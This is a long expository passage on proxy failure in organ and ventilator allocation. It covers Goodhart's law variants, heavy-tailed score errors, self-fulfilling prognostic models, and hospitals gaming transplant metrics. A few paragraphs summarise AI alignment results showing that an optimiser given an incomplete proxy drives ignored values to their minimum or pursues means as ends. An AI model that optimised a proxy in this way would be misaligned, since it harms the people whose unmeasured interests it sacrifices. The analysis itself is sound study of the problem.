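A better measure could count taxes paid and care given, and subtract what a replacement would supply, but it would still add to past disadvantage. *Production losses associated with premature mortality in 28 European Union countries* notes that poorer groups have both higher death rates and lower output. A ranking by output would therefore give less treatment to people who already die sooner. Illness itself also lowers the score. In *Estimation of lifetime productivity loss from patients with chronic diseases*, Taiwanese men aged 25 to 34 with kidney failure had expected lifetime earnings of about $152,000, compared with $388,000 for similar men without it. A patient who had to give up work years ago would rank below one who fell ill last month.

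The deeper objection is that ranking patients by productivity denies them equal standing. A public health service owes Lucia treatment as a citizen, and if her place in line depends on her usefulness to others, she no longer has a claim of her own. *Economic evaluation of health promotion for older people* treats whether to include productivity as ultimately a normative question.

 

### Health workers in a pandemic

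Many people who reject social worth as a criterion would still vaccinate nurses first. In 2009, advisers to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention drafted guidance on rationing ventilators during an influenza pandemic. According to Sanford, they cited the outcry over Seattle and rejected any ranking by a person's overall worth. They allowed for the possibility of giving essential health workers priority, but called it "highly controversial" and required good evidence that it was necessary and would work.

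Evidence that giving health workers priority saves other patients is easier to find for vaccines than for ventilators. A vaccinated nurse can stay at work, while one who needs a ventilator may not return before the epidemic ends. Suppose a nurse has a 50% chance of surviving on a ventilator, another patient has a 70% chance, and both will die without it. Choosing the nurse means 0.2 fewer expected survivors between the two. If one in five nurses who survive returns in time to help, this nurse has a 10% chance (0.5 × 0.2) of surviving and doing so. To make up the difference, a nurse who returns would have to save an average of two patients whom no colleague could have saved.

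When giving the nurse priority would save more lives, doing so is compatible with equal standing, unlike ranking patients by wages. The priority serves to save lives, as the ventilator does, and it ends with the emergency. It also depends on a person's job, so it has to cover the cleaners and technicians a ward can't run without. Persad and colleagues' worry about abuse in the choice of occupations applies here, because hospital managers would probably help write the list.

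Gratitude for the risks that staff have taken is a separate argument for giving them priority. It would cover a nurse who will never work again, but it rewards past conduct, and a hospital that accepts it must explain why a bus driver infected at work gets no priority.

### Social support as a condition of listing

A judgment of a patient's worth can reappear as a prediction of survival. US transplant programs still ask who will look after a patient at home. They have a sound medical reason, because recipients must take anti-rejection drugs for life, attend frequent appointments and get help after surgery. Seattle's committee reasoned in much the same way. A housewife on the committee thought that a businessman's strength of character would help him keep to the treatment, and a labor leader thought that a large family would stop a man from giving up.

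In a survey by Ladin, Emerson and colleagues (2019), *Excluding Patients From Transplant Due to Social Support*, US transplant professionals estimated that about one in ten of the patients they evaluated were ruled out for a transplant because of inadequate social support.

Evidence that social support predicts transplant outcomes is weak. Dew, DiMartini and colleagues (2007) pooled 147 studies in *Rates and Risk Factors for Nonadherence to the Medical Regimen After Adult Solid Organ Transplantation* and found little correlation between social support and whether recipients followed their treatment. A review by Ladin, Daniels and colleagues (2018) also found little evidence that social support predicts adherence or outcomes.

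However, these studies mostly compare recipients who had some help with recipients who had more, because programs turn away the patients with the least support. Patients with nobody to help them might do much worse without this appearing in the data. The findings are a better reason to doubt fine distinctions, such as whether a sister who lives an hour away counts as adequate support, than to ignore social support altogether.

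A program can also test the criterion by providing the support a patient lacks, such as somewhere to live in Seattle for the housewife from Walla Walla. If a patient with no car and no family does well once the hospital arranges transport, lodging and a paid carer for the first weeks, the obstacle was money.

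## Goodhart's law: four ways a proxy fails when it is optimised

A hospital that lists only patients with a carer at home gives families a reason to name one, whether or not that person will provide care. As Goodhart's law predicts, having a named carer would soon be poor evidence that a patient will be looked after.

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The psychologist Donald Campbell had made a similar point in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), first presented in 1974, which warned that the more a number counts in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'*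 (1997), which discussed audits of British universities.

### The four variants

None of these statements explains why the measure fails, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the paper's basic model, an agency cannot observe its goal directly, so it sets a cutoff on some measure and selects whatever scores above the cutoff.

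**Regressional** failure occurs because no measure is exact, so the people with the highest scores tend to be those whose errors ran in their favor. Marco and Nadia would gain equally from a liver, but the laboratory happens to read Marco's blood test slightly high, so he goes first even though nobody has cheated or misunderstood anything. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact measure.

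In an **extremal** failure, the relationship between measure and goal does not hold at extreme values. Suppose an agency fits a benefit score to patients with MELD scores between 15 and 30. In that range, each extra point adds 0.2 years to the gain from a transplant, because sicker patients have more to lose by waiting. The agency then applies the formula to Omar, who has a MELD score of 40, and predicts two more years of gain than for a patient at 30. But Omar is so ill that the operation will probably fail. The formula may have been too simple, or the disease may behave differently above some point. Either way, ranking patients by the score puts the extreme cases first, and the agency has the least data about them.

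**Causal** failure occurs when the decision maker's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the outcome. For example, doctors might notice that patients with more albumin in their blood live longer after a transplant, and so give albumin infusions to everyone on the waiting list. The test results would improve, but the livers that were failing to make albumin would not. The doctors would be right about the correlation and acting in good faith, but wrong to expect that raising a sign of health would improve health itself.

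**Adversarial.** Someone with a different goal influences the measure. An agency gives priority to patients in intensive care because it wants to save the most urgent ones. Petra is stable, but her hospital moves her there to save its own patient. Some transplant hospitals have gamed real rules similarly. When the agency's own incentive creates the conflict, Manheim and Garrabrant treat it as a separate case, the "cobra effect". The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

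The variants often occur together. For example, a hospital that games a score can push its patients into a range where the formula was never tested. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) argues that "proxy failure" is a single process found wherever a system pursues a goal by selecting or rewarding on a proxy, with examples from school tests to addiction and animal courtship. This explains the adversarial variant persuasively, since a peahen choosing among tails and an agency choosing among hospitals both reward whoever produces the signal most easily. It fits Marco's case less well, because the laboratory's error would have been just as large if nobody had used the result.

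### How much of a high score is luck

The size of the regressional effect can be worked out. Let *B* be a patient's true benefit from a transplant and let the score be

S = B + E

where *E* is an error with an average of zero, independent of *B*. Assume that both follow normal curves. The expected benefit of a patient with a given score then lies on a straight line, whose slope is the covariance of *B* and *S* divided by the variance of *S*. Because the error is independent of the benefit, that covariance is just the variance of *B*. So

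expected benefit = average + k × (score − average), with k = var(B) / (var(B) + var(E))

If true benefit and error both have a standard deviation of 2 years, each variance is 4 and *k* is 4/8, or one half. The scores have a standard deviation of √8, or 2.83 years. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top patient scores about 7.1 years above average. About 3.5 years of that lead is true benefit, and the rest is error.

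| Patients on the list | Top patient's score above average | Top patient's true benefit above average | Benefit of the truly best patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.1 years |
| 100 | 7.1 years | 3.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 1,000 | 9.2 years | 4.6 years | 6.5 years |

The score is still well worth using. It achieves about 70% of the gain over the average that perfect knowledge would, while a lottery would achieve none. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses the same kind of model and finds that the expected score of the best of *N* candidates grows roughly with √(2 ln N), while the genuine share of the gain stays fixed. The genuine gain therefore also grows with *N*, as the third column of the table shows. The paper goes too far when it concludes that only better proxies help, because stronger optimization helps too.

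Shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change the order, so when all patients' errors are equally large, the patient with the top score still has the highest expected benefit. An agency that promised 7.1 years per liver would deliver less than it promised, but it would still choose the right patient. The order can go wrong when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose Quentin scores 7 years above average, but a sparse medical record gives that score an error with a standard deviation of 4 years. Quentin's *k* is 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2, so the expected benefit is 1.4 years above average. Rosa scores only 4 years above average, but her error has the usual standard deviation of 2 years, so her expected benefit is 2.0 years above average and she should go first.

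*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional variant the easiest to overcome, since Bayesian statistics provides this correction. In transplantation, however, the correction would move patients with thin records down from the top of the list, and these are often the patients who have had the least access to doctors. Improving Quentin's record would help Quentin more than lowering the score.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this failure is ordinary measurement error, and so falls outside a law about things going unexpectedly wrong. That seems right for normally distributed errors, which make the score less useful but do not make it work against its purpose. The objection is less convincing when the errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are far more common than in a normal distribution.

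Suppose, for example, that typing mistakes add 20 years to the score in one record in a hundred. A list of 100 patients then has a 63% chance of including at least one such record. If it does, one of the affected patients will almost certainly rank first, even though these patients are, on average, no better candidates than anyone else. The mistakes reduce the top patient's expected true benefit from 3.5 to about 1.5 years above average.

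El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyze the general case and find that normally distributed errors produce only a weak effect. If the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, however, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes three regimes. Selection stays useful when the goal has the heavier tail, but as the error's tail grows heavier, selecting harder becomes useless and then harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops these categories without assuming that the error is independent of the goal, which matters in medicine because the sickest patients may also be the hardest to predict.

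Most allocation scores have a ceiling, which limits how far one mistake can raise a patient's score. MELD stops at 40, and the UK liver score counts at most five years of survival. A mistake can still move a patient to the top of the list.

### Proxies that leave something out

So far the score has measured the right thing with some error. A score may also omit part of what people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions, optimizing such a score does unlimited harm. Their model has a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot that changes the world on the person's behalf. They assume that:

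- the person always prefers more of each attribute
- resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them
- the robot's score rises with some attributes and ignores at least one
- the robot keeps going until the score is as high as it can get

If the process settles, every ignored attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could raise the score by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute the score includes, so the process would not have settled.

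That needn't be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable. The stronger result adds two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one ignored attribute must be able to fall very low. For any level of value, however low, one of the possible states at or above it then has the highest score. From that state, the robot can trade a little of the ignored attribute for a higher score. The state with the highest score overall must therefore have a value below that level. This holds for every level, so there is no limit to how bad the outcome can get.

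Rewarding a proxy can improve outcomes at first and worsen them later. Suppose a transplant program puts effort *x* into operations and *y* into aftercare. Its value to patients is x + y, and its resources limit x² + y² to 100. The program starts with 4 units of operations and 9.2 of aftercare, worth 13.2. If managers reward operations alone, value first rises to 14.1, when both are at 7.1, and anyone who evaluated the reward at this stage would call it a success. Value then falls to 10 as the program shifts all its effort to operations.

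An allocation rule that only reorders a list doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The proof assumes that there is always another option with slightly less of what the score omits and slightly more of what it counts. A list of 100 patients offers only 100 choices, and may not include such an option. The rule stops optimising once it has picked the top patient, and at worst it gives the liver to the person on the list who would benefit least.

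A score that omits part of the gain can do worse than a lottery. Suppose the gain it counts has a standard deviation of 1 year, the gain it omits has a standard deviation of 2 years, and the correlation between them is −0.6. The covariance between the score and the total gain is then 1 − (0.6 × 1 × 2), or −0.2, so patients with higher scores tend to gain less overall. The UK liver score could have this problem because it omits years of life beyond its five-year horizon.

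The theorem comes closer to applying over several years, when hospitals can respond to the score by changing whom they list, how they treat waiting patients and where they spend money. Each change can take resources from something the score doesn't measure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes help. The first is to forbid any change in the attributes the score ignores. In the example, this would mean fixing aftercare at its current level before rewarding operations, but it is hard to do for attributes nobody has thought of. The second is to keep revising the score so that it covers whatever people currently care about most per unit of resources. Each round brings some improvement if the robot wastes nothing and acts slowly compared with the people revising its score. Transplant agencies may struggle to revise their scores quickly enough. The UK took four and a half years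 to replace the liver score that disadvantaged cancer patients.

A proxy that covers everything that matters can still fail if it also rewards the wrong thing. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy rewards a means to the goal one-twentieth as much as the goal itself. After the goal is reached, no reward is available for a long time, so the best policy under the proxy is to stay with the means forever. By analogy, a clinic that received a small fee for each week of preparation for surgery, and a large fee for each operation followed by months of unpaid aftercare, might earn the most by preparing patients indefinitely.

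### Predictions that make themselves true

In principle, comparing scores with outcomes reveals most of these failures. Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to catch because the outcomes appear to confirm the score. A model gives a patient a low chance of survival, doctors withhold or withdraw treatment, and the patient dies as predicted.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model used to decide who may have ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital doesn't offer them ECMO, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the prediction for this group falls to 0%. ECMO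 may have improved since, but nobody would find out, because the hospital doesn't give it to these patients.

Even an accurate model can do harm in this way. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. A hospital that used to treat everyone decides to spare those with the shortest predicted survival from treatment. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner. But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiation, so the hospital withdraws radiation from the patients who benefit from it.

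With invented figures for 100 patients of each type, the effect looks like this:

| | Fast-growing tumors | Slow-growing tumors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, everyone treated | 40 | 70 | 0.65 |
| Alive at six months, only slow-growing tumors treated | 20 | 70 | 0.75 |

The policy causes 20 deaths, even though the model now ranks patients better. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would consider the model a success.

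Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in this simple setting, the AUROC can never fall when a hospital treats only the patients with good forecasts and the treatment harms nobody. Whether the change is good depends on what the hospital did before. A higher AUROC means that patients with poor forecasts lost a useful treatment if the hospital used to treat everyone, or that patients with good forecasts gained one if it used to treat no one.

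A calibration check would reveal a discrepancy here, since the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumors and only 20% survived. But this warning sign is ambiguous because helpful models lose calibration too. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse, staff give fluids and steroids, and the collapse never comes, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model stays calibrated after hospitals begin to use it, it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Retraining would remove even the ambiguous warning sign, since the new model would correctly predict 20% survival.

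The proofs cover models with a single yes-or-no characteristic and hospitals that previously treated everyone or no one. Real triage is messier, but the loop doesn't depend on those simplifications. It depends on whether the rule favors patients with good or bad forecasts. Ventilator plans based on SOFA favor patients with good forecasts, so they risk fulfilling their own predictions. Liver allocation based on MELD favors patients with bad forecasts, and a transplant then prevents the death that MELD predicted.

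Doctors' forecasts can produce the same loop without any software. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 people who were in a coma after their hearts had been restarted. For 1,431, the outcome with full treatment could not be known, mostly because doctors had limited or withdrawn life support. Small panels drawn from 38 experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left the hospital alive with full treatment.

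| Chance of recovery | At least one expert thought it was this high | All experts on the panel thought so |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 63.8% of cases | 15.9% |
| 5% or more | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% or more | 14.2% | 1.3% |

The study shows how little can be learned from the records. Counting every uncertain case as a possible recovery would raise the share of good outcomes from 26% to 86%, and the records cannot show where in that range the true share lies. The experts could not determine it either, because their own experience came from patients whose life support other doctors had withdrawn. The study doesn't show that most of these patients died needlessly, since a 1% chance of recovery is a low threshold and families may reasonably refuse further treatment at 5%.

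*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about, as when a patient who was going to die anyway dies after doctors turn off the ventilator. Only the first kind leads to the death of a patient who would have survived, but both leave the same entry in the records, so both prevent learning.

The outcomes of patients who did receive prolonged care give some idea of what is missing from the records. According to UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026), more than a third of patients who were fully dependent three months after the injury had regained at least partial independence by two years, yet doctors often withdraw life support within the first three days. These survivors had probably looked more promising from the start, so the figure can't be applied directly to the patients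 who died.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would slow the loop, but if hospitals have always refused to treat a group, almost all of its outcomes were influenced in this way, leaving little to learn from. A better design predicts survival both with and without the treatment, as the UK liver score tries to do, although such estimates go wrong if doctors chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favor trials that randomly choose which teams or hospitals use the model, as do Balcarcel and colleagues. These trials judge the model by patients' outcomes instead of its accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues concede that such a trial can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

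### When a proxy stays useful

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable optimiser causes catastrophe unless its proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. It also proves that if the optimiser's capabilities are limited enough, even a modest amount of information allows some proxy to improve on the present. Ranking an existing list is a fairly weak form of optimisation. In the normal model, going from 100 patients to 4,550, the average number in a US liver match run, raises the top score by less than half. Hospitals that can change the inputs optimise much harder, so a score is more reliable when it uses facts that are hard to alter, such as age. A blood result that a second laboratory can confirm is also reasonably safe, but a doctor's decision to admit someone to intensive care is not.

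Large errors do the most damage at the top of the list, where they are also easiest to find. Rechecking the first few patients' results before offering the organ would remove many of these errors and thin the tail of the error distribution.

Regular checks have to compare the score with the construct as well as the target variable. For the UK liver score, that would mean following some patients well past five years. For a ventilator plan, it would mean finding out how patients below the cutoff do when they are treated, which a hospital cannot learn if it turns them all away. The hospital could assign 5 of every 100 ventilators by lottery among these patients. If 60% of patients above the cutoff would survive on a ventilator and the forecast of 20% for those below it is correct, about two fewer patients would survive per 100 ventilators. If the forecast is too pessimistic, the difference would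 be smaller, and the hospital would learn that its cutoff is in the wrong place.

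## How hospitals and agencies change their behaviour to meet a metric

Before 2002, US liver patients in intensive care ranked higher on the transplant waiting list than other patients, and their own doctors decided whom to admit. In 2003 three Chicago hospitals settled federal claims that they had put patients in intensive care to move them up the list. The switch to the MELD score in March 2002 removed the advantage, because MELD uses only blood results. The economist Jason Snyder found in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (2010) that liver patients' use of intensive care then fell, most steeply where several hospitals competed for the same livers. The switch did not change which patients medically needed intensive care.

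A sudden change in the figures can come from falsified records, from lawful treatment that doctors choose partly for its effect on the ranking, or from good care that patients had not been getting before, so the change alone does not prove misconduct.

### Balloon pumps and heart status

In October 2018 the US replaced its three urgency levels for adults waiting for a heart transplant with six statuses, which depend heavily on the machine supporting the patient's heart. Patients on ECMO can qualify for status 1, and patients on an intra-aortic balloon pump, which inflates and deflates inside the main artery in time with the heartbeat, can qualify for status 2. A stable patient with a durable left ventricular assist device (LVAD), an implanted pump that people can live with at home, goes into status 4. The designers had good reason to rank temporary devices higher, since patients on them had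 been dying at the highest rate. But doctors choose the device, so they can influence the patient's status.

More than 25% of candidates entered the list at status 1 or 2, whereas about 6% would have done so if treatment had stayed the same. OPTN/SRTR reports that patients supported by ECMO alone or a balloon pump alone received 8.8% of heart transplants in 2017 and 33.1% in 2019. Many hospitals have since moved to the Impella, a small pump that doctors thread into the heart through an artery. By 2024, 45.3% of recipients had one of these three temporary devices as their only mechanical support.

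The most suspicious rise in device use was among patients whom it does not generally help. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* examined people with congenital heart disease or heart muscle that is too stiff or too thick. Most joined the waiting list at status 4 but tended to have reached status 2 by the time of their transplant, apparently through the use of balloon pumps. More of them received hearts, with no increase in short-term complications. The practice was lawful and probably helped these patients, but it moved them ahead of others.

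Balloon pumps also carry risks, including bleeding and poor blood flow to the abdominal organs (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026, *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*).

There is a more favorable explanation for some of the increase. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* compared high-urgency patients who were not on ECMO before and after the reform:

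| | Before (2014–2018) | After (2019–2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by a balloon pump | 12% | 42% |
| Time on the waiting list | 71 days | 19 days |
| Died while waiting | 19% | 7% |
| Alive three years after transplant | 86% | 85% |

A balloon pump is a reasonable way to support a patient for 19 days but a poor one for 71. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* adds that doctors can insert the pump through an artery near the shoulder, which lets patients walk and exercise while they wait. Shorter waits may therefore have made the pump a better treatment.

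The fall in deaths is harder to interpret, because moving healthier patients into the high-urgency group lowers its death rate even if nobody lives longer. Figures for the whole adult list avoid this problem. According to OPTN/SRTR, deaths fell from 14.9 per 100 patient-years in 2013 to 8.7 in 2019, then barely changed, reaching 8.4 in 2024. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of candidates in status 2 rose from 20.2% to 31.0%. Much of the later growth in device use seems to have changed who got a heart first without lowering the death rate on the list.

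The transplant network took a similar view of status 2, which was filling up with patients whose risk of death resembled that of status 3 patients. It approved stricter criteria for balloon pumps and similar devices in December 2023 and put them into effect in September 2025.

### Exceptions for hearts and livers

Hospitals can request an exception for a patient who does not meet the criteria for a status. The 2018 reform was supposed to make this less common, but *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* reports that exceptions make up about 30–40% of listings. Regional boards approve more than 95% of requests, and most of the rest succeed on appeal. Because the boards review requests after the hospital submits the listing, a patient can receive a heart before the board decides.

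If exceptions went only to patients as ill as others in the same status, the two groups should die at similar rates while waiting. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* found that exception patients in statuses 1 and 2 died less often than patients who met the standard criteria, while those in statuses 3 and 4 died more often. The study still concludes that the placements are roughly right, because exception patients in the top two statuses died much more often than either group in the lower statuses. That is a fair defense of the average request, but a patient in status 2 can still lose a heart to a less sick patient with an exception. The same problem appears among children, whose waiting list uses separate rules. A March 2026 study led by Stanford Medicine found that children with exceptions were less sick than those who met the criteria for the same level.

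Exception points for liver patients had shown the pattern earlier. MELD often understates the danger to people with liver cancer, so from 2005 a typical cancer patient started with 22 points. As long as the tumor stayed within set limits, the score then rose every three months even if the patient wasn't getting sicker, while patients scored only on their blood results moved up only if they got sicker. Hospitals could also request points for other conditions from a regional board, whose members came from hospitals in the same region and would soon be submitting their own requests.

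Massie and colleagues (2011) followed 88,981 US liver candidates in *MELD Exceptions and Rates of Waiting List Outcomes*. Between 2002 and 2008, the share with cancer exceptions rose from 10.5% to 15.5%, and the share with other exceptions rose from 7.0% to 13.5%. More liver cancer and better scanning could explain some of this increase. Exception patients also had less than half the odds of dying on the list compared with other candidates at the same priority, which those factors cannot easily explain and which shows that the exception points were too generous even if every diagnosis was genuine.

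In May 2019 a national review board replaced the regional ones and began sending requests to reviewers across the country. Most standard exceptions now carry a fixed score, typically three points below the median MELD score at which patients in the area receive transplants. If the median is 28, a cancer patient gets 25, and that score no longer climbs automatically but changes only if the median does. Unusual cases still require reviewers' judgment.

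### A heart score built on blood tests

Zhang, Narang and Jasseron (2024), in *Development and validation of a risk score predicting death without transplant*, called the six-status system "susceptible to manipulation" and proposed a replacement, the US Candidate Risk Score. A revised version appeared in *JAMA* in October 2026. It estimates the risk that a patient will die, or become too ill for a transplant, within six weeks. It uses five blood measurements (albumin, bilirubin, sodium, kidney function and BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain) and four categories of device.

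HealthDay (2026) reports that the new score had an average AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.693 for the six statuses. The researchers reran the offering sequences for 45,530 donor hearts. Under the existing rules, the patient ranked first had an 11.2% risk of dying within six weeks without a transplant. Under the new score, the figure was 15.7%. The higher figure is better because the ranking is meant to find the patients closest to death. About two-thirds of the actual recipients would have ranked lower under the new score.

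The figure would have been 23.0% with a single national ranking that ignored distance, according to UA.News' *US develops more accurate index for allocating donor hearts*. The study does not estimate how many deaths the score would prevent or how long recipients would live, so the score, like MELD, measures only urgency.

The score still counts devices, so hospitals could game it, though they would gain less. Suppose, using invented figures, that a patient's blood results imply a 6% risk of death and that a balloon pump raises the predicted odds of death by half. Inserting the pump would raise the predicted risk to 8.7%, moving the patient ahead of anyone whose predicted risk is in between. Under the current rules, the same pump can move a patient from status 4 to status 2, ahead of everyone in status 3.

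Leaving devices out would create a worse incentive. ECMO can bring blood results close to normal in a patient who would die within hours without it. A score based on blood results alone would rank that patient low and give doctors a reason to delay treatment until the results got worse. Lyden, White and Parker report in *Exploring a New Framework for US Heart Allocation* that the network's heart committee raised a related concern about LVADs. An interim version of the score therefore let blood results count differently for patients with an LVAD.

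The researchers fitted the score to records from 2019 onward, when hospitals were already responding to the six statuses. If many fairly stable patients had balloon pumps in those years, the score will treat the pump as a weaker sign of danger than it once was. If hospitals then stop using pumps to gain priority, the patients who still have them will be sicker than the score assumes. The agency would have to re-estimate the weights after every large change in practice.

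### Falsified records in Germany

Blood tests are harder to manipulate than the choice of a device, but hospitals can lie about them. In 2012 investigators found that staff at the university hospital in Göttingen had reported false data to Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in Germany and seven other countries. The staff had listed some patients as being on dialysis when they were not.

MELD assigns a creatinine of 4 to anyone who has had dialysis twice in the past week. The patient in the first section had a creatinine of 1.5 and a MELD score of 22. A false report of dialysis would raise that patient's score to 32 and the predicted risk of death to more than two and a half times its real level.

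A national commission then audited all 24 German liver programs for 2010 and 2011 and found serious violations at four of them. Recording dialysis that never took place was fraud with no benign explanation, unlike using a balloon pump in a patient who may not need one. Prosecutors charged the Göttingen surgeon with attempted manslaughter of patients who had lost their place on the waiting list, but the court acquitted him in 2015 and a higher court upheld the acquittal two years later. The judges did not find that he had accepted the deaths of others as a consequence. Falsifying waiting-list data was not a specific crime at the time. Parliament made it one in 2013, punishable by up to two years in prison.

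The harm may have spread well beyond the four hospitals. The number of deceased donors in Germany fell from 1,200 in 2011 to 876 in 2013. It had already fallen from 1,296 in 2010, before the scandal, so lost trust cannot explain the whole decline.

### Report cards for transplant programs

A national registry publishes a report twice a year on each US transplant program, covering measures such as deaths on the waiting list and survival of the transplanted organ after one year. From 2007, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that pays for most US kidney transplants, could end payments to a program with poor one-year results. A program failed if deaths or organ failures exceeded the expected number by more than three and by more than 50%, and the excess was statistically significant (p < 0.05).

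For a kidney transplant program with five expected failures, an ordinary Poisson calculation puts the tenth failure over the limit. A surgeon at a program that already has nine therefore has a strong reason to turn down a frail patient or an imperfect kidney, even when the transplant would probably help.

Schold and colleagues (2013) studied 203 kidney programs. The 46 that received a poor rating later performed 22.4 fewer transplants on average, while the others performed 7.8 more. Dolgin and colleagues (2016) found that after the 2007 rule, liver programs removed more patients from the waiting list as too sick for surgery, but survival after transplantation did not improve.

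A program with bad results perhaps ought to shrink, and insurers may send patients elsewhere after a poor report, so not all of the lost volume reflects risk avoidance. The formula for expected failures also adjusts for the condition of patients and organs. In 2016 researchers at the registry reported that programs did not get worse ratings for using high-risk kidneys. If they were right, many surgeons were avoiding risks that the formula already accounted for. But fear of a bad rating can change what surgeons do even if the rating is fair.

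Hospitals may also time transplants around the reporting windows, which close in April and October. Anagnostides and colleagues found a statistically significant rise in heart transplants and accepted offers each May, which would be consistent with hospitals putting off risky operations until a new window opens. However, the effect is small and there was no equally clear pattern for October, so staffing or other seasonal causes could also explain the rise.

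CMS relaxed its threshold in 2016 and stopped using one-year outcomes to reapprove programs in 2019, partly because it thought the standard was making programs avoid some patients and organs. The transplant network kept monitoring survival but in 2022 began adding measures of how often programs accept organ offers and how many of their patients die waiting. A newer payment scheme for about 100 kidney transplant hospitals, which began in July 2025, initially gave 60 of 100 points for the number of transplants, 20 for accepting offers and 20 for organ survival. CMS's *Medicare Program Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant Access* (2026) revised the scheme for its second year. The incentive now favors doing more transplants, which creates the opposite risk, that hospitals will accept organs their patients would do better to refuse.

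### Procurement organizations and research pancreata

Each of the 55 US organ procurement organizations serves its own area. Until recently, CMS judged them partly by figures they reported about themselves, including how many deaths in the area could have led to donation. An organization that recognized fewer possible donors looked more successful. A rule of December 2020 replaced that denominator with an estimate from death certificates and set two measures:

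- donation rate: donors as a percentage of potential donors
- transplantation rate: organs transplanted as a percentage of potential donors

An organization in the top quarter on both measures keeps its area. One that reaches the median on both, but not the top quarter on both, has to compete for its area, and one that falls below the median on either loses its certification. CMS bases the cutoffs on the previous year's results and allows for statistical uncertainty in the organizations' favour.

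Both measures counted a pancreas recovered for research, even if no patient received any part of it. A law of 2004 had required CMS to give credit for pancreata used in research on islet cells, which make insulin. CMS predicted in 2020 that the effect would be minimal. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Organ Procurement Organizations Conditions for Coverage* (2026), the rule it proposed in January 2026, gives the numbers that followed:

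| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreata recovered for research | 562 | 573 | 1,448 | 1,819 | 2,004 |

Suppose an organization has 1,000 potential donors and 375 transplanted organs, a rate of 37.5%. The median in a recent report was 38.56%. Adding 15 research pancreata raises the rate to 39.0% without benefiting any patient on the waiting list, and that is enough to keep the organization's certification if we ignore the statistical allowance.

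Demand from registered islet-cell trials does not appear to explain the growth in pancreas recoveries. There were 16 active trials with room for 325 people in October 2023, and four with room for 108 by November 2025. Laboratory studies can use pancreata without appearing in a trial registry, so some of the growth may be real research. CMS says that organizations "may have used" these organs to mask their performance on transplants. It does not accuse them of fraud, and the rule largely encouraged them to count research pancreata.

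The loophole also makes the benefits of the 2020 measures harder to judge. CMS points out that the median transplantation rate rose by 7.3% from 2021 to 2023, compared with 1% from 2017 to 2019. But from 2021 to 2023 the number of research pancreata also grew by 1,246, equal to 2.7% of the 45,407 transplants CMS counts for 2023. Part of the improvement may well come from these pancreata, although a change in the total need not change the median by the same amount. The rest is probably a real increase in transplants, since the number performed rose from 42,889 in 2022 to 48,150 in 2024. Better organ preservation and wider use of donors whose hearts had stopped also contributed to the increase, so the measures do not account for all of it.

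A more serious worry is that pressure to find donors endangers patients who are still alive. In July 2025 a federal review of an organization based in Kentucky examined 351 cases in which a planned donation did not go ahead. It found concerning features in 103 of them, and in at least 28 the patient may not have been dead when the organization began procurement. The review did not compare these cases with earlier years, so it cannot show that the new measures caused the failures. But neither measure penalizes unsafe conduct, which CMS has to catch through inspections.

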